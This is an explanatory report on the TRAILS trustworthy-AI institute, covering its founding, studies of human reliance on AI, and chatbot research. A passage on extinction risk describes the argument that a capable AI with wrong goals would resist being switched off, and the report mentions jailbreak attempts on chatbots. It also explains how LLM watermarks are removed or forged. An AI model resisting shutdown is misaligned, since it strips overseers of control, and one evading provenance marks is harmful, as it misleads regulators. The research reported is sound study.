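# TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law &amp; Society: research, seed grants and policy work

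## The founding of TRAILS in 2023 and its idea of trustworthy AI

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a consortium of four American universities that studies what makes artificial intelligence systems deserve trust and how people decide whether to trust them. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, announced the institute on May 4, 2023. NSF funds it together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its researchers include computer scientists, psychologists, education researchers and a specialist in data governance. The institute awards part of its funding as seed grants, which are small awards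 for starting new projects.

### The award and the people

TRAILS is part of a national network of AI research institutes. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to lead other agencies in funding these institutes, each a partnership of several universities and outside organisations, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024). Seven institutes started in 2020 and eleven in 2021, and the network had grown to 29 by 2025, according to AIVO, the hub that connects them. NSF opened the third round in October 2021 with a call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), which listed six themes. TRAILS won the theme on trustworthy AI and was one of seven institutes NSF announced in that round, at a total cost of $140 million. An older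 institute in the network, led by the University of Oklahoma, also had "trustworthy AI" in its name, but there the term meant the accuracy and reliability of weather and climate models. For the new theme, NSF wanted broader research that covered what trust is, how to build systems that merit it, and the ethical and social setting, all within one framework.

The call offered between $16 million and $20 million per institute, and TRAILS received the maximum. The award runs from June 1, 2023 to May 31, 2028, according to the University of Maryland's project listing, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*. It is a cooperative agreement, a form of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work, and NSF pays it out in stages. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a commercial copy of federal award data, shows $2.25 million committed at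 the start and $17.2 million by September 2025. NSF promised "partial support" from NIST in the call but gave no figure there or in the announcement, so NIST's share is unclear. NIST staff were also to work with the institute on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods.

Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, became director and lead investigator. The University of Maryland's launch release, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists the other posts. Katie Shilton, who studies ethics and technology at Maryland's College of Information Studies, led participatory design, and Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist, led technical methods. Two George Washington professors led the remaining research areas: David Broniatowski, an engineer who works on human decision-making, and Susan Ariel Aaronson, a scholar of international data governance.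 Virginia Byrne of Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore, was to lead community projects on AI in education. Valerie Reyna, a Cornell psychologist, joined to study how people interpret AI output.

The outside partners at the launch were small and included the DataedX Group, which teaches data skills; Arthur AI, which monitors machine-learning models; Checkstep, a content-moderation company; FinRegLab, which researches financial technology; and Techstars, which backs start-ups. Daumé explained the choice on launch day in Technical.ly's *With NSF support, a group of tech and policy experts teamed up*. He said working with Google, Microsoft and Facebook is fine, "but these voices get heard loudly already". He wanted a network of smaller firms and public bodies that AI affects strongly.

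### Four research areas and one claim

The award's two fields of application are social media platforms and energy-intensive systems, such as autonomous ones. To see how the four areas divide the work, suppose a social media platform uses a model to delete abusive posts, and the model keeps deleting harmless posts in a minority dialect.

Participatory design gives the people whom a system affects a part in deciding what it does and how engineers build it. Here, researchers would ask which mistakes the dialect's speakers most want the filter to avoid, and at what stage those speakers could still change the design. Researchers in the methods area would ask whether engineers can train a filter that respects those priorities and still works when abusive users misspell words to get past it. Sense-making, Broniatowski's area, concerns what people understand, such as what a user concludes when the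 platform says a post was "87% likely to be hate speech", and whether the number helps anyone spot a wrongful deletion. Governance concerns the rules around the system, such as what records of its data and decisions the platform must keep so that a user or a regulator can contest a deletion.

Broniatowski justified the third area by telling Technical.ly that developers already had plenty of measures and algorithms meant to make AI transparent, but hardly anyone had evaluated what these did for users or whether they worked. He planned user studies to find out.

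The TRAILS mission statement connects the areas with the claim that there is "no trust or accountability in AI systems without participation of diverse ...". This is a strong claim because it makes participation necessary, while most advocates would only call it helpful. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "trust" means.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system reasonable to rely on, whether or not anyone does. Calibrated trust means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

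If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its trustworthiness on this narrow measure is the same for everyone who uses it, but those users can still fare very differently.

| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Rejects half of the wrong answers | 80 | 10 | 0 | 89% |
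| Rejects 20 answers at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | n/a |

If a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right, a user who accepts everything acts on 20 wrong answers, and one who catches half of the errors acts on ten. Neither is perfectly calibrated, but the second is closer. A third user, who has heard that the system is 80% accurate, rejects one answer in five at random. This user discards 16 good answers to avoid four bad ones, and the remaining answers are no more accurate than before. Knowing a system's average accuracy is therefore not enough for calibrated trust; the user also needs some cue about the individual answer. In its call, NSF had asked for systems that could provide such cues by estimating their own reliability in each situation and telling users about their limits in time.

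Real users who become warier usually reject some right answers along with the wrong ones. If acting on a wrong answer does harm *e* and losing a right one does harm *c*, a user who rejects ten wrong answers and *r* right ones is better off as long as 10*e* is greater than *rc*. This is nearly always true for drug doses but may not be for film recommendations.

Daumé drew the same distinction at the launch. In the University of Maryland release, he said that people "overtrust" AI systems with things the systems cannot do, and so give power to systems that do not act in their interest. He said they also "undertrust" systems that could help them. The stated aim was for people's trust in a system to match its trustworthiness.

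### Gist and verbatim

People have to understand a system's output to calibrate their trust in it. For this, the institute drew on fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna developed with the psychologist Charles Brainerd. The theory holds that people store information in two forms at once, a verbatim form that keeps the exact words and numbers and a gist that keeps the bottom-line meaning, such as "this is risky". Adults mostly base their decisions on the gist, even when they remember the numbers, and experts in a field tend to rely on it more than novices do.

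The standard evidence comes from a puzzle that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people they asked, 72% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman then described the same options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. With this wording, 78% took the gamble.

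Reyna and Brainerd explain the switch by gist. In their account, people reduce the first version to a choice between "some people are saved" and "some are saved or none are", and they prefer the first because saving some is better than saving none. In the second version, they prefer "some die or none do" to "some die". Reyna and Brainerd tested this by deleting the phrase about the zero outcome. Readers could still work out that outcome from the rest, so the deletion should have changed little if people were calculating with the numbers. Instead, the effect largely disappeared, which is hard to explain unless the contrast between "some" and "none" was causing it.

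Broniatowski applied the idea to AI in a report for NIST, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), two years before TRAILS was founded. He uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that produced an output, and "interpretation" for an account of what the output means to a person, given the system's purpose and that person's goals. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanation might be that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio added 0.31 to a risk score, which an engineer can use to find a fault. The applicant needs an interpretation, such as "you already owe too much, given what you earn, for a loan of this size".

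A transparency tool can describe a model with perfect accuracy without helping its users understand it. A danger at least as serious is that a clear, plausible gist attached to a wrong output may well persuade people to accept that output. Interpretability helps with calibration only if it also helps users notice errors, and that has to be measured separately.

### Does trust require participation?

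Taken literally, the founding claim is false, because people trust many things they had no part in designing. NSF gave two examples in its own call, cars and electric lighting, which people trust because they are reliable, predictable and governed by measurable standards. And if people already rely too much on AI systems built without them, as Daumé worries, then trust evidently does not require participation.

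It is easier to defend a narrower claim, that participation is a way to find out what trustworthiness consists of in a given case. Reliability matters only once someone has decided what a system should do, and the people it affects know things about that which its developers don't. Daumé described this to Technical.ly as a question of whether the values "baked into" a system match those of the people it affects. The claim is plausible for a content filter or a benefits system, but less so for a tool that detects faulty welds.

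A company can consult people about a product without giving them any influence over it. It can hold workshops, record what participants say and still ship the product it had planned, while benefiting from their time and reputations. This criticism predates AI. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked forms of public involvement by how much power they transfer, and classed consultation as a form of tokenism. Mona Sloane and colleagues brought the argument to machine learning in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020).

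In its award abstract, TRAILS plans for communities to take part in every stage of development, while a design can still change, and to make informed choices about adopting a technology, which should include the choice to decline it. Ethnographers will also study the institute and its partners to record how technical choices turn into governance. This self-scrutiny is unusual and welcome. But the plan gives participants no veto, and a university consortium cannot make a company obey a community panel. Evidence that participants influenced a project would be a decision that changed because they objected.

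Increasing trust can also do harm. Moving a user from the second row of the table to the first raises trust, but it also raises the number of wrong answers acted on from ten to 20. Some of the founding language encourages this kind of increase in trust. NSF opened the theme by linking trustworthiness to faster "acceptance and adoption". The mission statement describes trustworthy systems as ones that users, developers and deployers "see as accountable, responsible, and unbiased". A good advertising campaign could create that impression without improving the systems. Participation might even make the problem worse if being consulted leads people to think better of a system that is no better.

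Daumé answers that people should trust an AI system no more and no less than it deserves. He is right, but this means the institute cannot count rising trust as success, since a project also succeeds when it teaches people to rely less on a bad system.

### Snake oil and extinction

Daumé applied similar thinking to the AI market in 2023. "There's a lot of snake oil out there," he told Yahoo Finance, in an article that the institute republished as *AI Snake Oil is Here, and It's a Distraction, says Daumé*. He said companies were selling how the technology works instead of what it can accomplish. Customers who believe that pitch overtrust the technology. The headline attributes slightly more to Daumé than the article does. It was the reporter who described hype as "distracting" from discussions of safety, and Siddharth Garg, an engineering professor at New York University, who called for concentrating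 on foreseeable short-term harms.

The article appeared during a debate about which dangers deserved attention. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The argument behind the statement was roughly that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, but nobody knows how to make sure that such systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist being switched off, and its makers might not get a second chance to get it right. On this view, even a modest probability of extinction justifies working to prevent it in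 advance.

Critics thought this drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. An essay in Scientific American said the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) blamed a wealthy tech elite and warned that a dogmatic concern for the far future could justify sacrificing people alive today.

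Daumé's quoted remarks do not settle the question of risk from future AI systems. Firms oversold their products in 2023, but that is little evidence of what later systems would be able to do, and a person can believe both that today's chatbots are overhyped and that their successors could be dangerous. The disagreement was mainly over where limited attention and money should go. The institute's founding plan prioritised present harms, focusing on excluded communities, opaque systems and misplaced trust. Some members later studied questions closer to those raised by people worried about future systems, including evasive behaviour by AI models.

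### Telling the institute's work from its members' work

Much of that later research was not paid for by TRAILS. The institute's news pages list its own grants alongside a $1.8 million award from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an Open Philanthropy grant to the Maryland computer scientist Furong Huang, and robotics work supported by the chipmaker NVIDIA. All of this work involves TRAILS members.

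Two records help show whether TRAILS funded a piece of work. The institute announces its seed grants by round, so a project on one of those lists has TRAILS money. For papers, the record is the acknowledgements, where authors credit their funders by award number. The National Science and Technology Council and HigherGov both list the TRAILS award as 2229885, and readers can search NSF's public repository by award number. Papers that cite this award often cite several other grants too, so the citation does not show that TRAILS paid for the whole study. If a result has neither a seed grant nor the award number behind it, it is safer to call it work by a TRAILS member. Examples include Broniatowski's NIST report and fuzzy-trace theory, which is decades older than the institute.

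## 2023 and 2024: the first grants, studies of reliance and tests of watermarks

TRAILS announced its first eight seed grants on January 24, 2024, eight months after its launch. They totaled just over $1.5 million, according to *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024), a release from UMIACS, Maryland's institute for advanced computer studies. Five more grants, worth $685,000, followed on September 10, according to UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024). Because new grants take time to produce results, the main findings by TRAILS members in these two years came from other work. One came from a fact-checking experiment whose paper acknowledges the TRAILS award. Others came out of a watermarking dispute among Maryland computer scientists that began before TRAILS existed.

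### Thirteen seed grants

In the first round of grants, Marine Carpuat and Ge Gao of Maryland asked how people judge whether a machine translation is correct. They planned to study users who differ in language fluency and experience with the software, then find ways to teach them where it tends to fail.

Daumé, Furong Huang and Zubin Jelveh of Maryland joined Donald Braman, a law professor at George Washington, to work on "effort-aware fairness". A fairness measure based only on current figures treats two borrowers with the same credit score alike, even if one of them has risen from a much lower score. The team wanted measures that could account for that improvement. It also planned algorithms to help auditors find unfair decisions and perhaps correct them. A third team, Soheil Feizi of Maryland and Robert Brauneis of George Washington's law school, studied image generators. They asked whether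 a model's version of an artist's style is distinctive enough for legal protection, and whether anyone can tell if a particular artwork was in the training data.

The second round focused mainly on health, transport and emergencies. Reyna and Broniatowski planned to compare how much people trust health information from generative AI and from humans, especially when the information is false. Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia of Maryland, with Broniatowski and Erica Gralla of George Washington, planned to simulate social media during a disaster. They would vary the algorithm that decides what users see and the structure through which users interact, and hoped to learn which kinds of platform spread vital information without also spreading harmful content.

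In most of the 13 project descriptions, members of the public are research subjects. A few projects go further, such as a plan to develop home robots while working with families of autistic children. No description includes a point at which participants could change or stop a design. Short announcements omit a lot, so they are weak evidence of how the teams worked, but the projects as described are a modest start for an institute that calls participation indispensable.

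The first round's figures also do not add up. TRAILS announced eight grants totaling $1.5 million, an average of about $188,000, but gave $150,000 as the most that any grant was worth. The second round's figures are consistent, since five grants of $115,000 to $150,000 can total $685,000. UMIACS's version of the first announcement includes the total but not the range, as does GW Today's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024). An editor may have noticed that the range was wrong, or may just have shortened the sentence. The total may also have included money for a second year, because first-round projects could apply for renewal. Only a grant-by-grant breakdown would settle the question. The total is the safer figure, since all the versions agree on it.

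### The classroom project and its $4.5 million successor

One second-round grant went to four researchers at Morgan State and two at Maryland: Jing Liu, who studies education policy, and Wei Ai, an information scientist. They planned to adapt AI tools for mathematics teaching to music, visual arts and physical education. One such tool, Liu's earlier system M-Powering Teaching, analyses the transcript of a lesson and counts, for example, how often the teacher picks up on a student's idea or asks an open question rather than a yes-or-no one.

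Less than six months later, a Maryland-led team that included Liu and Ai received a far larger award, $4.5 million from the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers to Build AI Database to Improve Math Learning Outcomes* (2025) announced the award that March. The team plans to record 300 fourth to eighth grade math teachers over three years and publish a dataset that links the recordings to lesson plans, surveys and test scores.

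TRAILS later presented this as a success for its seed programme. In *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*, a July 2025 release in Maryland Today, Broniatowski said that a project from the "first round" in the fall of 2024 led to a series of grants, culminating in the $4.5 million. The first round was actually in January, but the classroom project is on the September list, so the season is right and the round number is probably wrong.

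The larger claim is also doubtful, because Liu's work on mathematics teaching had outside money well before the seed grant. M-Powering Teaching won $250,000 from the Learning Agency, an education nonprofit, according to Maryland Today's *How AI Support Could Add Up to Better Math Teaching*. The $4.5 million team includes his partners on that project, Heather Hill of Harvard and Dora Demszky of Stanford, but none of the four Morgan State researchers. Maryland Today's *AI Analysis of Classroom Teaching Aims to Boost Math Learning* lists a university Grand Challenges grant in 2023 and $1.5 million from NSF in 2024, and puts the TRAILS grant "around the same time" as the NSF one. The University of Maryland College of Education's *AI Goes to School for Math-Instruction Study* credits the Grand Challenges grant with the project's initial support and does not mention TRAILS.

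The subject matter also makes it unlikely that TRAILS money started this line of work, though it may well have helped the team. The seed project was meant to extend existing mathematics tools to other subjects, whereas the foundations paid for more data on mathematics.

### Checking facts with a chatbot or a search engine

Chenglei Si of Stanford worked with Daumé, the Maryland computer scientist Jordan Boyd-Graber and others on one of the first experiments to credit the TRAILS award. It tested whether a language model helps people tell true claims from false ones, and whether it helps more than search results do. The paper acknowledges partial support from TRAILS, an Army grant and a Shanghai research centre.

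In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues recruited 80 people online and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements from Wikipedia to fool other players, so they were harder than average. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search system. A third saw a short verdict and explanation from ChatGPT, based on the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, and the last saw the paragraphs together with the third group's explanation.

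People with no help were right 59% of the time. The paragraphs raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%, and the one-point gap between them is well within chance. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's own verdict was right on only 78% of the claims, and the averages don't show how people did on the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
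|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Search paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have suspected an error. Those who did catch a mistake often noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. A more capable model would presumably contradict itself less often.

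A rough calculation from the table suggests that explanations give better overall accuracy than search paragraphs once the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. If *p* is the share it gets right, that is the point where 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) exceeds 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*). If the table's rates held as the model improved, explanations would look better and better on average, but people would still miss most of the model's remaining mistakes.

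These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023 and each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. But the pattern has appeared again with a newer model. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could search the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and the third saw an explanation from a language model.

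An ideal checker would have accepted 70% of the answers. People with the article accepted 72%, those with passages 65%, and those with the model's explanation 87%. Combined with the overall accuracy figures, these rates imply that people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers when they had an explanation, 26% when they had the article and 19% when they had passages. People with passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 2% for those with explanations. The test was hard on explanations because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong.

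Explanations seem to do less harm when the evidence is easy to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with two source documents that opened in the same window. People followed wrong verdicts 39% of the time when the model explained its verdict, 32% when it explained its uncertainty, and 36% when it gave no explanation. The differences were not statistically significant. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. However, every group had the documents, so the study cannot show how much they helped. Participants could also choose to "do more research", which was easier than having to call a claim true or false. Still, two documents are a more realistic amount of reading than the ten paragraphs in the 2023 experiment, which came to nearly 1,900 words per claim. Designers who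 want people to check an AI system's answer would do well to put a small amount of evidence next to it.

### How a text watermark works

Readers can also judge a text by where it came from. In January 2023, four months before TRAILS began, Tom Goldstein, who later joined the institute, and his group at Maryland proposed a watermark that would let software recognise a language model's output.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) add a step before the draw. The previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

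With the bonus they used in their main example, two equally likely words end up with probabilities of 88% and 12% if only one is green. When the next word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the bonus changes very little. This protects the quality of the text but leaves hardly any watermark in predictable passages, such as computer code or a famous quotation.

A detector needs the rule for making the lists, but it does not need the model. It rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number that are green and *γ* the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the test score is

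*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 words, each counted as one token, and half the vocabulary is favoured. A writer who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green words, give or take seven. If the detector finds 140, the surplus is 40 and *z* is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Chance would produce a score that high in fewer than one in a hundred million texts.

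Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging a text when *z* is above 4, which in theory would wrongly flag about three human texts in 100,000. At that rate, a university that checked a million honest essays would wrongly flag about 30. In the researchers' test on 200-token passages, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones, and most of those it missed were predictable text.

### How well the marks survive

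The paper's test passages came straight from the model. Feizi's group, also at Maryland, studied what happens when someone tries to remove a watermark. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues found that detectors, including watermark detectors, became much less reliable after deliberate attempts to evade them. They also showed that people could forge a watermark to make human text look machine-written.

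Their theoretical argument was more ambitious. It uses the distance *d* between the distributions of machine and human text, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. They proved that a detector given one text of each kind can pick out the machine's with probability at most 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2. This limit is 68% at *d* = 0.2, and it falls toward 50%, which is no better than guessing, as machine writing approaches human writing. A watermark deliberately increases the distance, so the limit is a problem for watermarking only if someone can reverse that increase without ruining the text.

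Defenders of detection replied that longer texts give a detector more evidence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, a Maryland team that included Furong Huang, argued in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that detection remains possible with enough text unless human and machine writing have identical distributions. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Goldstein's group tested watermarked passages that people had thoroughly reworded and found that the watermark could still be detected after about 800 tokens on average.

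Both sides are partly right, as the *z* formula shows. With half the vocabulary favoured, a text that is 70% green reaches the threshold of 4 at 100 tokens. If editing lowers the share to 55%, the detector needs 1,600 tokens, and at 50% it cannot detect the watermark at any length. A watermark can therefore remain detectable in a long report after a fair amount of editing but become undetectable in a short post or product review, the kind of text that people running fake accounts would want to produce in bulk.

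Watermarks on images raised similar doubts. Huang and Goldstein led a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, in which teams tried to remove watermarks from AI-generated images, according to TRAILS. The winning team removed about 95% of them with little loss of image quality. Goldstein deserves credit for helping to organise a public attempt to break the kind of tool he had worked on. TRAILS announced the competition in its news, but neither round of seed grants includes it or the papers by Feizi's and Goldstein's groups.

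The dispute mattered because governments were starting to rely on watermarks. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar tools, and an executive order that October directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on them. If a watermark is easy to remove, it will remain mostly on content from people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI. Forgery may be worse, since a forged watermark could discredit a genuine photograph or document.

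The EU still began requiring AI-generated content to be marked on August 2, 2026. In June, the European Commission had published a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and a hard-to-remove watermark among the code's measures, so a provider need not depend on a single mark. About 190 organisations had signed the code by August, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic now marks its models' text worldwide, using a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. As in the Maryland design, the preceding words and a secret key influence the choice of the next word, but Anthropic says its method leaves the overall odds of each word unchanged.

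The old weaknesses remain, and Anthropic concedes most of them. It expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that short passages may not carry a reliable signal, and that a mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or only proofread it. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) also notes that attackers can remove or imitate some watermarks.

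Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a mark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) examined, without the secret key, a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A published test found nothing. A redesigned one found a suggestive pattern, but the result was inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers its detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Regulators can use watermarks to trace text from companies and users who cooperate, but they should not treat a missing mark as a sign that a person wrote the text.

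### Early policy work

In February 2024 the University of Maryland joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the Commerce Department set up under NIST. More than 200 companies, universities and other groups joined at the start. They were to help write guidelines on watermarks, on red teaming (deliberately testing a system for harmful or faulty behaviour) and on measuring what AI models can do. Membership gave Maryland's researchers a way to show findings like Feizi's to the people drafting federal guidance, but with so many members, it is weak evidence of influence.

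TRAILS also publicised an event on data governance, the rules for how organisations collect, use and share data. The grants directory Granted AI reproduces the headline, *Addressing Gaps in Data Governance to Promote Trust in Generative AI*. One gap at the time was that developers trained their models on vast amounts of text and images from the web, but no general federal law made them disclose what they had used, so an illustrator who suspected that a model had been trained on her drawings had little way to find out short of suing.

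Brauneis built a public database of the many lawsuits over AI. It covers far more than copyright, including disputes over hiring algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. A lawyer or a legislator's aide can use it to see which questions courts are handling and which might need a new law. The database is a poor guide to how much harm AI does, because many people who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm never learn the reason, and few of those who do can afford a lawyer. Brauneis's first-round grant with Feizi was for work on artistic style and training data. The database is on neither list of seed grants, so this report treats it as a member's work.

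The first round of grants funded one policy tool, a prototype website that would summarise TRAILS research for policymakers and sort it by issue. Aaronson and Broniatowski received the grant and planned to test whether policymakers found the site useful.

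## 2025: chatbot studies, public audits and an auction to reward safer AI

Two of the first seed grants led to published studies of chatbots in 2025. One team checked whether chatbots give sound advice on quitting smoking, and another asked users how much they trust chatbots. A TRAILS member also proposed an auction that year to make AI companies compete on safety, but that work had other funding.

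### Advice on quitting smoking

Lorien Abroms, a public health researcher at George Washington, led the smoking project with Broniatowski. In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines for Smoking Cessation*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) compared three chatbots built on OpenAI's models. Sarah is a health assistant from the World Health Organization. The team made BeFreeGPT to counsel smokers on quitting and gave it a US medical guideline and a National Cancer Institute booklet to draw on. BasicGPT was close to plain ChatGPT, with little more than a limit on answer length.

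The researchers took 12 common searches from Google's autocomplete, such as "how do I quit smoking with gummies", and put each one to all three chatbots. Two reviewers scored the 36 answers on nine points. Six reflected advice from the booklet and the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that writes guidelines for doctors. These included whether an answer suggested nicotine replacement, prescription drugs or counselling, and whether it was free of misinformation. The other three were for clear language, empathy and keeping the conversation going.

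On average, the answers earned 57% of the points. Sarah scored 72%, BeFreeGPT 50% and BasicGPT 48%. Only 14% of answers earned the point for prescription drugs, and 22% contained misinformation. All three chatbots suggested gummies as a substitute for cigarettes, and BeFreeGPT and BasicGPT also endorsed necklaces and hypnosis.

Splitting the points into advice and manner changes the picture.

| | Sarah | BeFreeGPT | BasicGPT |
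|---|---|---|---|
| Six points on advice | 60% | 47% | 56% |
| Three points on manner | 97% | 58% | 33% |
| Answers with misinformation | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

Sarah led mostly because of its manner. Its advice was only slightly better than BasicGPT's, and BeFreeGPT's was the worst even though the guideline had been uploaded to it. With 12 answers per chatbot, these gaps could easily be due to chance, but they give clinics a reason not to assume that a chatbot will follow an uploaded document.

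The 57% is not a measure of accuracy, because a correct answer about nicotine gum lost a point if it didn't mention support from family. Two of the chatbots also had instructions to keep their answers to about 50 words. "Misinformation" included recommending any method the Task Force does not endorse, such as vapes, which Britain's National Health Service recommends to smokers who want to quit. Leaving out prescription drugs is a more serious fault, because a smoker who relied on these answers would usually not learn that such drugs exist.

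The researchers also tried five known tricks for making ChatGPT produce harmful or offensive text, and all five failed on every chatbot. They asked each question only once and used models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the scoring method is easier to reuse. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) describes a later pilot in which the team gave 23 smokers a version of its chatbot for four weeks. The pilot tested whether people would use the chatbot and find it acceptable, and was too small to show whether it helps anyone quit.

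### How users see chatbots

While Abroms and colleagues studied whether chatbots deserve trust, Jan Tolsdorf and Adam Aviv of George Washington University, Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland and others studied whether people trust them. For *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo et al., 2025), they surveyed 123 people in the United States in December 2024. They credit TRAILS with part of the funding and cite its award number.

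Participants rated statements from 1 to 5. To measure trust, the researchers adapted an existing scale with items such as whether a person could depend on chatbots completely. For fairness, they adapted a questionnaire about fairness in organisations. They wrote the risk questions themselves, asking how likely a chatbot was to produce outputs such as stereotypes, threats or false information.

People thought misinformation and unhelpful answers were the most likely problem (2.9 on average), ahead of discrimination (2.2) and offensive language (1.7). The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on three groups.

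| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Hesitant Skeptics (37 people) | Cautious Trusters (42) | Confident Adopters (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of misinformation or unhelpful answers | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk of discrimination | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Trust in reliability | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Fairness of decisions | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Use chatbots more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |

The second and third groups trust chatbots equally but disagree about the risks, so a single question about trust would not have distinguished them. Non-heterosexual participants were considerably more likely to be Skeptics. The groups are somewhat arbitrary, because five groups fit the data best by one standard measure. Tolsdorf and colleagues chose three partly because they were easier to interpret, and they warn that the sample is small.

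Frequent users were more trusting, but the survey cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or trusting people use them more. It also recorded opinions rather than behaviour, so someone who claims to depend on a chatbot completely may still check its figures, and a Skeptic in a hurry may use its answer unread. The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues measured how often people accepted a wrong answer. The survey has no such measure, so it cannot show which of the three groups has calibrated trust.

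The team's next study, *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), asked 254 people to look for problematic or unfair answers from a chatbot. In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. A $150,000 first-round seed grant supported the work, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*.

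Higher trust after a test can be justified if the person testing is good at finding faults. Someone like that who expected ten faults and found one has some reason to think better of the system. But Tolsdorf and colleagues concluded that most participants were not good at finding faults. These participants knew what to worry about but had no systematic way to look for it, and they also relied on surface cues, such as how useful the chatbot seemed.

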